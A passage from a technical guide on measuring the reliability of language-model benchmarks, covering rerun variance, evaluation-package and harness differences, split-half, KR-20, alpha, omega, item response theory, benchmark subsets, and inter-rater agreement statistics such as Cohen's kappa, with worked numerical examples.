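Someone who plans to run the benchmark once more needs a wider margin, because the new run will vary as well. The multiplier then applies to 0.63 × √(1 + 1/5) = 0.69, which gives 70.2 ± 1.9. A new score of 68.9 would fall within this range, although it lies outside the interval for the average. Builders who want others to confirm their scores should publish this wider margin too.

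Both margins cover the random variation that appears when the same people repeat the same procedure on the same items at about the same time. They do not cover chance in the choice of items, any error that all five runs share, or the effects of using other prompt wordings, computers, evaluation code or later versions of the model.

Repeated runs do not count as extra items, so five runs of a 200-item benchmark are not equivalent to a 1,000-item test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) points to the extreme case of temperature zero, where the repeats may be identical. A significance test that treated them as independent would give an unreliable p-value.

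Small benchmarks need more runs. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) ran a small DeepSeek model on it with ten random seeds and found a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The standard error of the mean would be 2.1 points with five runs and 1.5 with ten, and the paper recommends at least ten for benchmarks of this size. On larger benchmarks, much of the variation averages out. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered information, reports that the mean scores of three identical runs of GPT-5.6 Terra differed by at most 0.4 points, although the score on a single task changed by 5.9 points on average between two runs.

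### Missing reports and a false zero

Few papers report whether the evaluation was repeated. Anand collected 628 papers from 2024 to 2026, sampled 320 and found 227 that compared systems using a model judge. An automated coder found that 19.8% of the 227 stated whether the evaluation was run more than once. A person then coded 30 papers without seeing the automated answers and got 16.7%, compared with the automated coder's 20.0% for the same papers, a difference of one paper. These percentages may be too high, because the coding could not separate reruns meant to measure noise from repeated calls that only swapped the order of the answers. Software support is also limited. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a survey of evaluation packages, found that only 22.8% of them can estimate uncertainty.

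Even a builder who repeats the evaluation can get a misleading result. Anand had each judge score every answer three times, but the requests went through a gateway that stored responses and returned the stored copy whenever a request was repeated. As a result, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were initially byte-identical, and the estimated noise was zero. The scores alone would have suggested that the judges were perfectly consistent, but Anand discovered the problem because the log included an identifier for every response.

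Builders should therefore turn off caching and log these identifiers. If every repeat gives the same result at a temperature above zero, they should first suspect the evaluation setup.

### When others rerun it

A second team will usually have different computers. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and accuracy on AIME'24 varied by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the random seeds would account for part of that spread.

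Reruns by Hochlehnert and colleagues also overturned some published conclusions. The OpenRS developers had reported that extra training raised scores by 10 to 15% on several mathematics benchmarks. When the team ran one OpenRS model and the original model under the same conditions, the OpenRS model scored 28.9% on AIME'24 and the original scored 28.7%.

Other scores have proved more reproducible. Epoch AI found no significant differences between developers' own GPQA scores for leading models and those from its independent runs. That is reassuring, but a comparison based on 198 questions can miss a gap of several points. In Epoch AI's trials of different prompts and temperatures, average scores from 74% to 80% did not differ significantly.

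A second team's score can also depend on which company hosts the model. Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies and found that some returned empty or cut-off answers, while others refused requests because of rate limits. If the evaluation code marks these failures as wrong answers, the score partly measures the quality of the hosting. A team that gets a lower score than the original should count such failures before drawing conclusions about the model.

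A harder problem is that a hosted model can change while its name stays the same. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek made ten releases under the name "deepseek-chat" in 19 months. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, a 2026 study, tested GPT models on the same materials-science task for 18 months. After one change to the hosted model, the typical error in its predictions shifted by nearly half an electronvolt in a day.

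Changing a model judge can alter scores even if the models under test stay the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of judges that marked essays, using an agreement statistic where 1 means perfect agreement. One update of Claude Sonnet lowered agreement by about 0.11, and one update of Nova raised it by about 0.15.

A dated version name gives some protection, but outsiders can't check that it still refers to the same system. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine providers made this possible. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment on agents that adapt to an evaluator, which was a dated version of GPT-4o. A measure of the evaluator's influence averaged 1.18 in May 2026 but was exactly zero in all eight repeats in June. The paper attributes the change to a silent update.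 That may be right, but a fault in the experiment could also produce eight exact zeros, as Anand's gateway shows.

Open models can also change when someone else hosts them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months for shifts in their token probabilities. It identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with publicly available weights. Keeping a downloaded copy of the weights avoids this problem.

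If a model can't be downloaded, a benchmark builder can send it a few fixed prompts every day and watch for sudden changes in the answers. Running all the models in a comparison during the same few days also helps. Some ambiguity will still remain. *GardenBench* (2026), which repeats its tests daily, recorded GPT-5.6 Sol's best score, almost 75%, on July 26, 2026, and other models overtook it the next day. On July 29, OpenAI announced that it had altered the model after release. The daily scores alone do not show how much of the swing came from that change and how much was noise.

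### Rebuilding it from the description

The most demanding step is to have another team write its own evaluation code from the written description. *dQwen3.5* (2026), which presents a family of language models, reports something close to this in its re-evaluation of competitors' models. The new scores differed from 18 published ones by a median of about two points, but two scores on programming tests differed by roughly 13. The paper traces the large gaps to the way the original scripts generated answers or processed them afterwards.

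Scores from widely used packages can differ even more. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) ran the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through three such packages with the same stated settings.

| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% |
| BBQ (social bias) | Not run | 91.0% | 68.3% |

The scores differ by about 22 points on each benchmark, with Inspect higher on TruthfulQA and lower on BBQ. One reason is that the packages score different things. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of whole answers, whereas Inspect compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Each package also drew its own sample of 300 questions, so the gaps cannot be attributed to the code alone. The results still show that a list of settings may not be enough to reproduce a score.

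Smaller gaps between scores call for more caution. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared two packages on AIME'24 and found no difference for one model, but scores of 22.2% and 17.7% for another. With three seeds per package and a standard deviation of about 3 points between seeds, that 4.5-point gap could be due to chance.

Rescoring saved answers removes this doubt, because any difference must then come from the scoring. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) did this for a cybersecurity benchmark in which models rate the severity of software flaws. The original code left unreadable answers out of the total. Counting them as maximally wrong lowered the scores by up to 85.4 percentage points. Neither rule is obviously correct, so if a description omits the rule, a second team has to guess which one was used.

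For agents, a rebuild may also involve a new scaffold (also called a harness), and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), however, compared three widely used scaffolds and found that switching between them usually changed about as many outcomes as running the same one again. The paper recommends publishing a rerun of the original configuration next to every scaffold comparison. Without that rerun, a team that gets a different score after a rebuild can't tell whether the new software caused the change.

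### What a rerun repeats

An exact rerun repeats every flaw in the test. In one version of lm-evaluation-harness, the code for BBQ assumed that the "unknown" answers always appeared at certain positions in a list. According to *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, this assumption silently misclassified more than 8,000 cases. Rerunning the code on the same answers would have produced the same wrong score.

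A team that wrote its own scoring code might have caught that error. But if it used the same questions and answer key, it would still repeat any mistakes in them.

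## Measuring consistency across items and subsets

Rerunning a benchmark uses the same questions each time. To test whether different questions would rank the models the same way, a builder can either compare parts of the benchmark using scores from a single run or write a second set of questions.

### Splitting the items in half

The oldest method is to split the items in half, score every model on each half and correlate the two sets of scores. In the invented table of five models and six items, M1 to M5 score 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0 on the odd-numbered items and 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 on the even-numbered ones. The correlation is 0.56.

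This figure describes a test of only three items, and short tests are noisier than long ones. Psychometricians correct for the difference with a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

reliability of the whole test = 2r / (1 + r)

With r = 0.56, the result is 0.72. The correction assumes the halves are parallel, meaning each model has the same true score on both, and the errors have equal variance and are uncorrelated.

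The answer also depends on which items go into which half. Putting items 1 to 3 in one half and 4 to 6 in the other gives 0.40 after the correction. The ten possible even splits of the six items in this example give values from −0.08 to 0.88, with an average of 0.53. A single split is weak evidence when a test has few parts. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a test of how well language models monitor their own answers, set three of its six tracks against the other three. Across 20 models the correlation was 0.51, or 0.68 after the correction, but nine other splits were possible.

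### How much a longer test helps

The general Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test that is K times as long:

new reliability = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

Adding K equivalent tests together multiplies every model's true score by K, so the true variance is multiplied by K². The errors are independent and partly cancel, so the error variance is multiplied only by K. Suppose reliability is 0.5, with true and error variances of 1 each. At four times the length, the true variance is 16 and the error variance is 4, so reliability is 16 / 20 = 0.8. Reaching 0.9 takes nine times the original number of items.

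The new items have to be of the same kind as the old ones, which is hard to achieve. In *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?*, Lee (2026) calculated reliability for 889 sets of people's answers to tests and questionnaires. Tests with twice as many items had 21 to 23% less unreliability (one minus the reliability). For a test with a reliability of 0.80, the formula predicts that doubling the number of items would reduce unreliability by 44%. Lee compared different tests rather than lengthening the same test, so the formula may still hold for equivalent items. But doubling a benchmark by adding new topics may not give the full gain.

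### KR-20 and Cronbach's alpha

Instead of choosing one split, a builder can use all the items at once. For items marked right or wrong, the usual formula is KR-20, the twentieth in a 1937 paper by Kuder and Richardson:

KR-20 = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p) / Var(X))

Here k is the number of items, p is the share of models that solve an item, and Var(X) is the variance of the total scores. An example with four models and five items is small enough to work by hand.

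| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| p | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | |
| p(1 − p) | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | Sum: 0.875 |

The totals average 3, and their variance is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) / 4 = 2.5. So

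KR-20 = 5/4 × (1 − 0.875 / 2.5) = 0.81

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of one item. If the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the item variances, and KR-20 would be zero. Here the variance of the totals is almost three times that sum, because models that solve one item tend to solve the others.

Cronbach's alpha is the same formula with ordinary item variances in place of p(1 − p), so it also works for items marked out of ten. It is in effect the average split-half reliability over all possible splits. For the table of six items, alpha is 0.53.

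Both coefficients assume that the items' errors are unrelated and that every item reflects the models' ability equally strongly. If some items reflect it more strongly than others, alpha underestimates reliability. This is partly why alpha for the table above is below 1, even though no weaker model solves an item that a stronger one misses. If errors are related, as when five questions depend on understanding the same passage, alpha can overestimate reliability.

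Alpha is also a ratio, so it can stay the same while the scores change a lot. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people's answers to two questionnaires with answers generated by a language model. Almost none of the generated answers fell at the low end of the scale, and on one questionnaire the variance of the total scores was only 41% of the variance in the human totals. But the item variances had shrunk by about as much, so alpha stayed near .94, within .02 of the human values.

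KR-20 also does not measure how accurately the answers were marked. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* reports a KR-20 of 0.52 both for a model judge's verdicts and for an error-free answer key.

### What saturation does to KR-20

Now suppose that four stronger models take the same five items. Two of them solve everything, one misses only item 5 and one misses only item 4. The item variances add up to 0.375. The totals are 5, 4, 4 and 5, with a variance of 0.25, so

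KR-20 = 5/4 × (1 − 0.375 / 0.25) = −0.63

The estimate can be negative, even though a share of variance can't, because the only two items that still separate the models favor different models. The total scores therefore vary less than they would if the items were unrelated.

The items are about as noisy for the stronger panel as for the weaker one. The standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in a score, equals the standard deviation of the totals times √(1 − reliability). It is 1.58 × √0.19 = 0.68 items for the weaker panel and 0.50 × √1.63 = 0.64 items for the stronger panel. Reliability is lower for the stronger panel because its models differ less from one another. Rewording the five items would not raise it, but adding harder ones might.

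### McDonald's omega

McDonald's omega drops the assumption that all items reflect ability equally strongly. It starts from a model of how a score on one item comes about:

score = baseline + loading × ability + noise

The loading says how strongly the item responds to ability. Ability has a variance of 1 here, and the items' noise is independent. When the items are added up, their loadings add before squaring, whereas their noise variances simply add:

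omega = (sum of loadings)² / [(sum of loadings)² + sum of noise variances]

For four items with loadings of 3, 1, 1 and 1 and a noise variance of 1 each, omega is 36 / (36 + 4) = 0.90. The item variances are 10, 2, 2 and 2, so alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 16/40) = 0.80. If the loadings were all 1.5, both coefficients would be 0.90.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, recommends omega for benchmarks because most items are usually saturated and a few separate the leading models. Lee left omega out of the study of human tests, citing ten Berge and Sočan's argument that omega's assumption of a single underlying ability is false for tests with more than three parts.

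Omega is hard to calculate in practice because the loadings have to be estimated, and a panel of ten models gives little information about the loadings of 500 items. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) could calculate omega for only three of its questionnaire's five scales, because the other two had too many items for the procedure. For those three scales, omega was close to alpha. For most benchmarks, it is reasonable to report alpha and note that it may be somewhat low.

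### A high alpha does not mean one ability

A benchmark that measures two unrelated skills can have a high alpha, although people often take a high alpha as proof that a benchmark measures one thing. For example, a benchmark might have 50 mathematics questions and 50 law questions, and skill in one subject might be unrelated to skill in the other. Suppose each item has a variance of 0.20, and two items on the same subject have a covariance of 0.05. The item variances then add up to 20 and the variance of the total scores is 265, so alpha is 100/99 × (1 − 20/265) = 0.93.

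The total on such a test correlates only 0.71 with the mathematics score, so someone who needs a model for mathematics should ignore the total. Splitting the test by subject would reveal the problem, because scores on the two halves would be uncorrelated, but a random split-half would not, because each half would contain both subjects. Low consistency is not always bad. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* reports an alpha of 0.54 across its six tracks and says this fits theory, which predicts that the tracks measure partly different skills.

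The usual check is parallel analysis, which counts how many of the main patterns in the correlations between items are stronger than those in random data of the same size. If there is more than one, the benchmark should report separate scores. Whole benchmarks also overlap. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) found that two dimensions capture much of the information in models' scores on 133 benchmarks.

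### Error from the choice of items

Reliability coefficients describe a ranking. To put a margin of error on one model's score, a builder can treat the items as a random sample from all the questions that could have been on the test. The standard error of a proportion p on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that solves 70% of 500 items, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 0.0205, so the 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.0205, about ±4 percentage points.

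Suppose that a second model solves 67% of the same 500 questions, 3 points fewer than the first. The first model alone solves 30 of them, the second alone solves 15, and on the other 455 both are right or both are wrong. The difference per item is then +1 on 30 questions, −1 on 15 and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 45/500 − 0.03² = 0.089. The standard error of the gap is √(0.089/500) = 0.013, which gives a margin of ±2.6 points, smaller than the gap. If the models had answered separate sets of 500 questions, the margin would have been ±5.8 points, too wide to tell which model was better.

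The margin narrows because a question that is hard for both models lowers both scores and so has little effect on the difference between them. Only questions that suit one model better than the other still contribute error. Leaderboards that print a separate ±4 beside each model don't show this narrower margin, and readers who check whether two intervals overlap will often mistake a real difference for a tie. To calculate the narrower margin, readers need both models' results on each item.

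A reliability coefficient can also give a similar margin of error. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab, scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a reliability of 0.90, so the standard error of measurement is 5 × √0.10 ≈ 1.6 points. The difference between two models' scores includes the error in both, so its 95% margin is about ±4.4 points.

### Precision for weak and strong models

A single coefficient also hides the fact that a test measures some models more precisely than others. Item response theory (IRT) describes this by placing models and items on one scale. In its simplest version, the probability that a model of ability θ solves an item of difficulty b is

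P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty. An item is most informative at that point, and an item that a model is certain to solve says almost nothing about how good the model is. The information from one item is P(1 − P), and adding this up over the items gives the test information I(θ). Stanford AIMS Lab defines the reliability at a given ability as

reliability at θ = 1 − 1 / (I(θ) × variance of ability)

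Imagine 100 items that all have a difficulty of −2, and models whose abilities have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| Ability | Expected score | Information | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 50% | 25 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 88% | 10.5 | 0.90 |
| +2 | 98.2% | 1.8 | 0.43 |
| +3 | 99.3% | 0.7 | Below 0 |

If the models' abilities are normally distributed, the average over all the models is still about 0.86. It is high because most models are near the middle, but the benchmark can hardly distinguish between the strongest ones, which are usually the ones people want to compare.

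The benchmark measures ability less precisely for the model at +2 than for the weakest model in the table, even though the standard error of its score is smaller (1.3 points versus 5). Going from an ability of +2 to +3 raises the expected score by only 1.1 points, which is less than the 1.3-point standard error. Builders can restore precision at the top by adding items that the strongest models solve about half the time.

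### How reliable are tests for people?

In Lee's 889 real datasets, reliability often falls short of the conventional thresholds of .70, .80 or .90, which benchmark builders sometimes take as a description of what good human tests achieve. The datasets cover school tests, clinical questionnaires, personality inventories and attitude scales. Lee applied the same procedures to all of them, so the results don't depend on which coefficients researchers chose to publish.

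| Estimate | Median | Share below .80 | Share below .50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient (EAP) | .86 | 30% | 4% |
| Strict (WLE) | .80 | 50% | 10% |

Both reliability estimates come from item response theory (IRT). The strict one uses each person's ability estimate unadjusted, while the lenient one pulls the ability estimates towards the group average to reduce noise. Leaderboards publish unadjusted scores, so the strict estimate is the closer comparison.

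In 21 datasets, the strict estimate was negative. The test could not tell the people in them apart, which makes these datasets the human equivalent of the saturated panel. Another 27 estimates were negative at first only because some questions ran in the opposite direction from the rest and had not been reverse-scored. Reverse-scoring them raised the estimate for one well-known self-esteem scale from below zero to .89. A benchmark builder who gets a negative coefficient should therefore check the answer key before concluding that the items are faulty.

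Lee also found that reliability varied more between datasets from the same study than between studies. A coefficient from the paper that introduced a test is therefore a poor substitute for one calculated from new data. Lee treated the items as fixed throughout, so the reliability figures could be lower if the items were treated as a sample of possible questions.

### Random subsets of a benchmark

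Machine-learning researchers took up the same problem when large benchmarks became expensive to run. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) asked how the conclusions of HELM, a broad suite of language tests, would change if its builders had made other random choices. They took the scores of 37 models on HELM's 16 core scenarios, each a group of datasets. They then drew 1,000 random samples of 16 scenarios, with replacement, and measured how well the ranking of models from each sample agreed with the original. Their measure, Decision Impact on Reliability (DIoR), is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that agreement. They repeated the procedure with individual examples.

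In HELM, the choice of examples hardly affected how models ranked, and a tenth of the examples gave nearly the same ranking as the full set. The ranking depended much more on the choice of scenarios, so dropping whole datasets to save money was a bad idea. Even with all the examples, it was not certain which model ranked first. Removing a low-ranked model could also change the winner, because HELM scored each model by how often it beat the others.

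Later work has mostly tried to use fewer items. *tinyBenchmarks*, by Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, estimated a model's score on MMLU, a test of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, from 100 selected questions. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) used 200 times fewer items, and 95% of models moved by no more than a tenth of the leaderboard's length, which is up to five places on a leaderboard of 50 models.

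*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 of these methods on 19 benchmarks. Taking a random sample of items and fitting a regression to predict the rest did better than most of the more elaborate methods. But all the methods relied on new models resembling those already tested, and they became much less accurate for stronger models, which are the ones people most want to evaluate.

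Subsets can also rank models consistently with one another but differently from the full benchmark. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) repeatedly selected small sets of prompts with different random seeds. In some cases, the sets ranked the models almost identically (an agreement of at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but their rankings correlated less than 0.70 with the full benchmark's. A selection method that favours the same sort of question every time will produce consistent subsets whether or not those questions represent the full benchmark.

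The choice of datasets also remains a problem. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a comparison of methods for training agents to act, drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes, from 10 to 20 tasks. Larger subsets agreed better with the full leaderboard and produced a different winner less often. But a moderate random search could still find subsets that favoured a particular method. Researchers who choose their own dozen tasks should therefore settle on the list before they see any results.

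### Parallel forms

Comparing subsets can only show how the existing items behave. Parallel forms take more work because someone has to write a second set of items with the same topics, formats, difficulty and scoring rules.

The procedure for assembling test forms has to hold the mix of questions constant, because two forms with different mixes could disagree even if each were perfectly reliable. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly assembled sets of 1,000 questions in four ways, two of which copied the subject mix of well-known evaluations. Changing the mix changed the scores and some of the rankings.

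*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) created what it calls alternate forms by rephrasing each item without changing its meaning. This is a good check on sensitivity to wording, but it does not capture error from the choice of questions, because the underlying questions stay the same. Other benchmarks in the same field are even looser substitutes for an alternate form. *Benchmark^2* (2026) averages a benchmark's rank correlations with these other benchmarks and calls anything above 0.7 high. A low average could mean that the benchmark is noisy or that it measures something the others do not.

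*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents work in teams, comes closer to parallel forms because it compared its public tasks with a held-out set. The average score of the 25 leaderboard entries differed by 2.7 points between the two sets, so the sets were about equally difficult. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.87, so about one pair of entries in fifteen changed order. The split-half reliability of the tasks was 0.98, but this is a different kind of coefficient from tau, so the difference between them does not measure how much the new tasks reduced the consistency of the rankings.

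Similar rankings do not guarantee similar scores, as the invented Benchmark C illustrates. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which tests whether language models can construct benchmarks, therefore checks rankings and scores separately. It also checks the rankings of models that the builder could not query during construction, since a benchmark can overfit the models used to develop it.

New forms are also useful when old questions have leaked into training data, because the leak can raise scores on both halves of an old benchmark, and split-half reliability does not reveal it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks and found base models (models before any fine-tuning) that could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts. Giving no credit for those questions lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. This rule is harsh,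 because a model might have solved some of the questions without having seen them, and using a new form avoids having to guess which ones.

### Looking at single items

A low coefficient does not show which items are responsible. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, looked for questions on which better models do worse. They ranked six models by overall performance on a benchmark and asked each model every question 20 times. They flagged a question for review if the share of correct answers fell as overall performance rose, by more than chance would explain. They did this with two families of Qwen models and with a mixed group.

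| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science) | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU (many school and university subjects) | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 8% | 4% | 7% |

The test allows roughly one false alarm in twenty, so the figures for MATH are close to what chance could produce, while those for GPQA are far above it. A weaker model may outscore a stronger one because it knows more about one topic or because the scoring is faulty, so the result for GPQA does not mean that half of its items are defective. When Hu and colleagues read some of the flagged items, they found wrong reference answers, duplicate options and, for MATH, an error in their own code for extracting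 answers. The flags are useful for deciding which items to read first, but screening those items properly is a separate step.

The results for GSM8K depend heavily on which models are tested. Only 4% of its items looked suspicious with one model family, compared with 28% with the mixed group.

### Which population do the models represent?

Psychometric formulas usually treat the test-takers as a random sample from a population, such as all twelve-year-olds in a country. The models on a leaderboard are the ones somebody chose to test. Several may come from one company, and many share training data or descend from the same base model. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) tested eight models but counted them as about five separate training lineages. Its alpha of 0.56 across five tasks therefore rests on very little independent evidence.

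Suppose someone enters each of the four models in the KR-20 example twice under different names. KR-20 stays at 0.81, but a formula for its uncertainty counts eight models and gives a narrower interval, even though the duplicates add no information.

Related models can also share strengths on particular items. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) looked for questions that favour one model family after allowing for overall performance. It divided the models into two groups with no owner in common, and the patterns in one group partly recurred in the other, with median correlations of 0.31 to 0.59 depending on the benchmark. If several questions favour the same family, alpha counts the family's advantage as a true difference between models.

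The objection is therefore valid against any claim that a coefficient holds for models in general. It is weaker against a comparison between two named models. The margin of ±2.6 points in the earlier example depends on the assumption that the questions are a random sample, but it requires no assumption about the models, because the reader wants to know only about those two. A coefficient is still useful as a description of one panel if its author lists the models.

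Claims about other models need a different check, because repeating the runs only shows stability for the models tested. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* acknowledges this limit on its own near-perfect stability over repeated runs. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of library cataloguing tasks, resampled its 24 models instead of its items to see whether its ranking would still agree with rankings on real book collections if the set of models were different. The agreement held up, but an interval computed by resampling models will be too narrow if many of them are closely related.

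Builders can also recalculate their results on different groups of models. *BenchScope* (2026) did so for seven groups from one public leaderboard. The rank correlation between two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, stayed between 0.88 and 0.97, so the finding that they largely duplicate each other did not depend on which group was used. The estimated number of independent signals across all six benchmarks was less stable, ranging from 1.49 to 2.20. With only a few models, builders can instead leave out one developer's models at a time. If alpha drops from 0.9 to 0.6 without one developer's models, much of the original figure came from the gap between those models and the rest.

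## Measuring consistency across raters and model judges

The coefficients for items do not account for differences in marking. When models write essays, summaries or conversations, a person or a model judge has to mark them, and another rater might have given different marks.

### Three questions about a rater

Stanford AIMS Lab asks whether different model judges agree with one another, whether a judge agrees with itself when it marks the same answers again, and whether it agrees with people. If the benchmark has an answer key, the last question becomes whether the judge agrees with the key.

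A rater can agree consistently with other raters and with itself but still often be wrong. Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs of answers, and the longer answer is better in 60 of them. Three judges that always choose the longer answer will agree with one another on every pair and with themselves on every repeat, but they will be right only 60% of the time.

Self-agreement is the easiest of the three to measure, because it needs no second judge or answer key, but it is the least informative. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had self-agreement above 0.95 even though they strongly favoured answers in one position.

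### Cohen's kappa

Two raters will sometimes agree by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Here two invented judges mark the same 100 answers.

| | Judge B: pass | Judge B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: pass | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Judge A: fail | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.80. If each judge kept its own pass rate but handed out verdicts at random, both would pass 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the answers and both would fail 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, for a chance agreement of 0.50. Then

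kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Norman and colleagues found a large gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers that people have compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest kappa of the 21 judges, agreed with people on 84.9% of the pairs, but its kappa was only 0.51. The correction for chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the 84.9% leaves out pairs that people called ties. If there were only two verdicts, both equally common, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70.

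Kappa is the wrong measure when a correct answer key exists. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that anyone choosing a judge should then measure its accuracy, and that kappa's correction for chance is irrelevant. But plain accuracy can mislead when most answers are good. If 95 of 100 answers are good, a judge that passes all 100 is 95% accurate even though it catches none of the bad ones. Balanced accuracy averages the share of good answers that the judge passes (here 100%) and the share of bad answers that it fails (here 0%), which gives 50%.

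### When one verdict is rare

Kappa can be low even when two raters agree on most cases. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners looked at the eyes of 60 dogs and decided from each eye whether the dog was fit for breeding. The researchers then made an artificial version of the left-eye data in which "yes" and "no" were about equally common.

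| | Both "yes" | Only examiner 1 "yes" | Only examiner 2 "yes" | Both "no" | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left eyes | 52 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.18 |
| Left eyes, balanced | 27 | 6 | 1 | 26 | 88% | 0.77 |
| Right eyes | 51 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 98% | 0.91 |

One examiner said "yes" to 97% of the left eyes and the other to 88%, so they would have agreed on about 86% by chance. Their actual agreement was less than 3 percentage points higher, out of a possible 14.

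With few cases, kappa can even be negative. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, reports a kappa of −0.11 for one rating on which 78.6% of the marks matched exactly. Two raters can produce these figures with only 14 summaries. Suppose both give the top mark to 11 summaries, the first rater alone gives a lower mark to one, and the second alone gives a lower mark to the other two. Agreement is then 11/14 = 78.6% and kappa is −0.11.

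The low kappa for the left eyes points to a real problem, because the examination was meant to find the dogs that should not breed, and the examiners agreed on only one of the eight left eyes that either of them rejected. Statisticians call high agreement with a low kappa the kappa paradox, and researchers often treat the low value as an artefact of one answer being rare. But "no" was also rare for the right eyes, and kappa there was 0.91 because the examiners agreed on six of the seven eyes that either of them rejected. The left-eye kappa is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.38.

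Kowalska and colleagues suggest also reporting agreement for each verdict separately. For the left eyes, agreement on "yes" is 2 × 52 / (2 × 52 + 7) = 94%, and agreement on "no" is 2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 7) = 22%. They also describe an adjusted kappa, PABAK, which equals twice the raw agreement minus 1. PABAK is 0.77 for both versions of the left-eye data, so it does not show the difference that matters here.

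Safety benchmarks often have the same problem, because nearly every verdict on some criteria is "no". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside the corrected coefficients. Reporting agreement on the rare verdict would also be useful, since that verdict usually signals danger.

### Marks on a scale and larger groups of raters

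Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements equally, so a 4 and a 5 count as no closer than a 1 and a 5. If one judge marks four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a stricter judge marks them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the judges never agree exactly but rank the answers identically.

| Statistic | When to use it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, categories without an order | −0.23 |
| Weighted kappa, squared differences | Two raters, ordered marks | 0.71 |
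| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | Any number of raters, including when some marks are missing | 0.71 |
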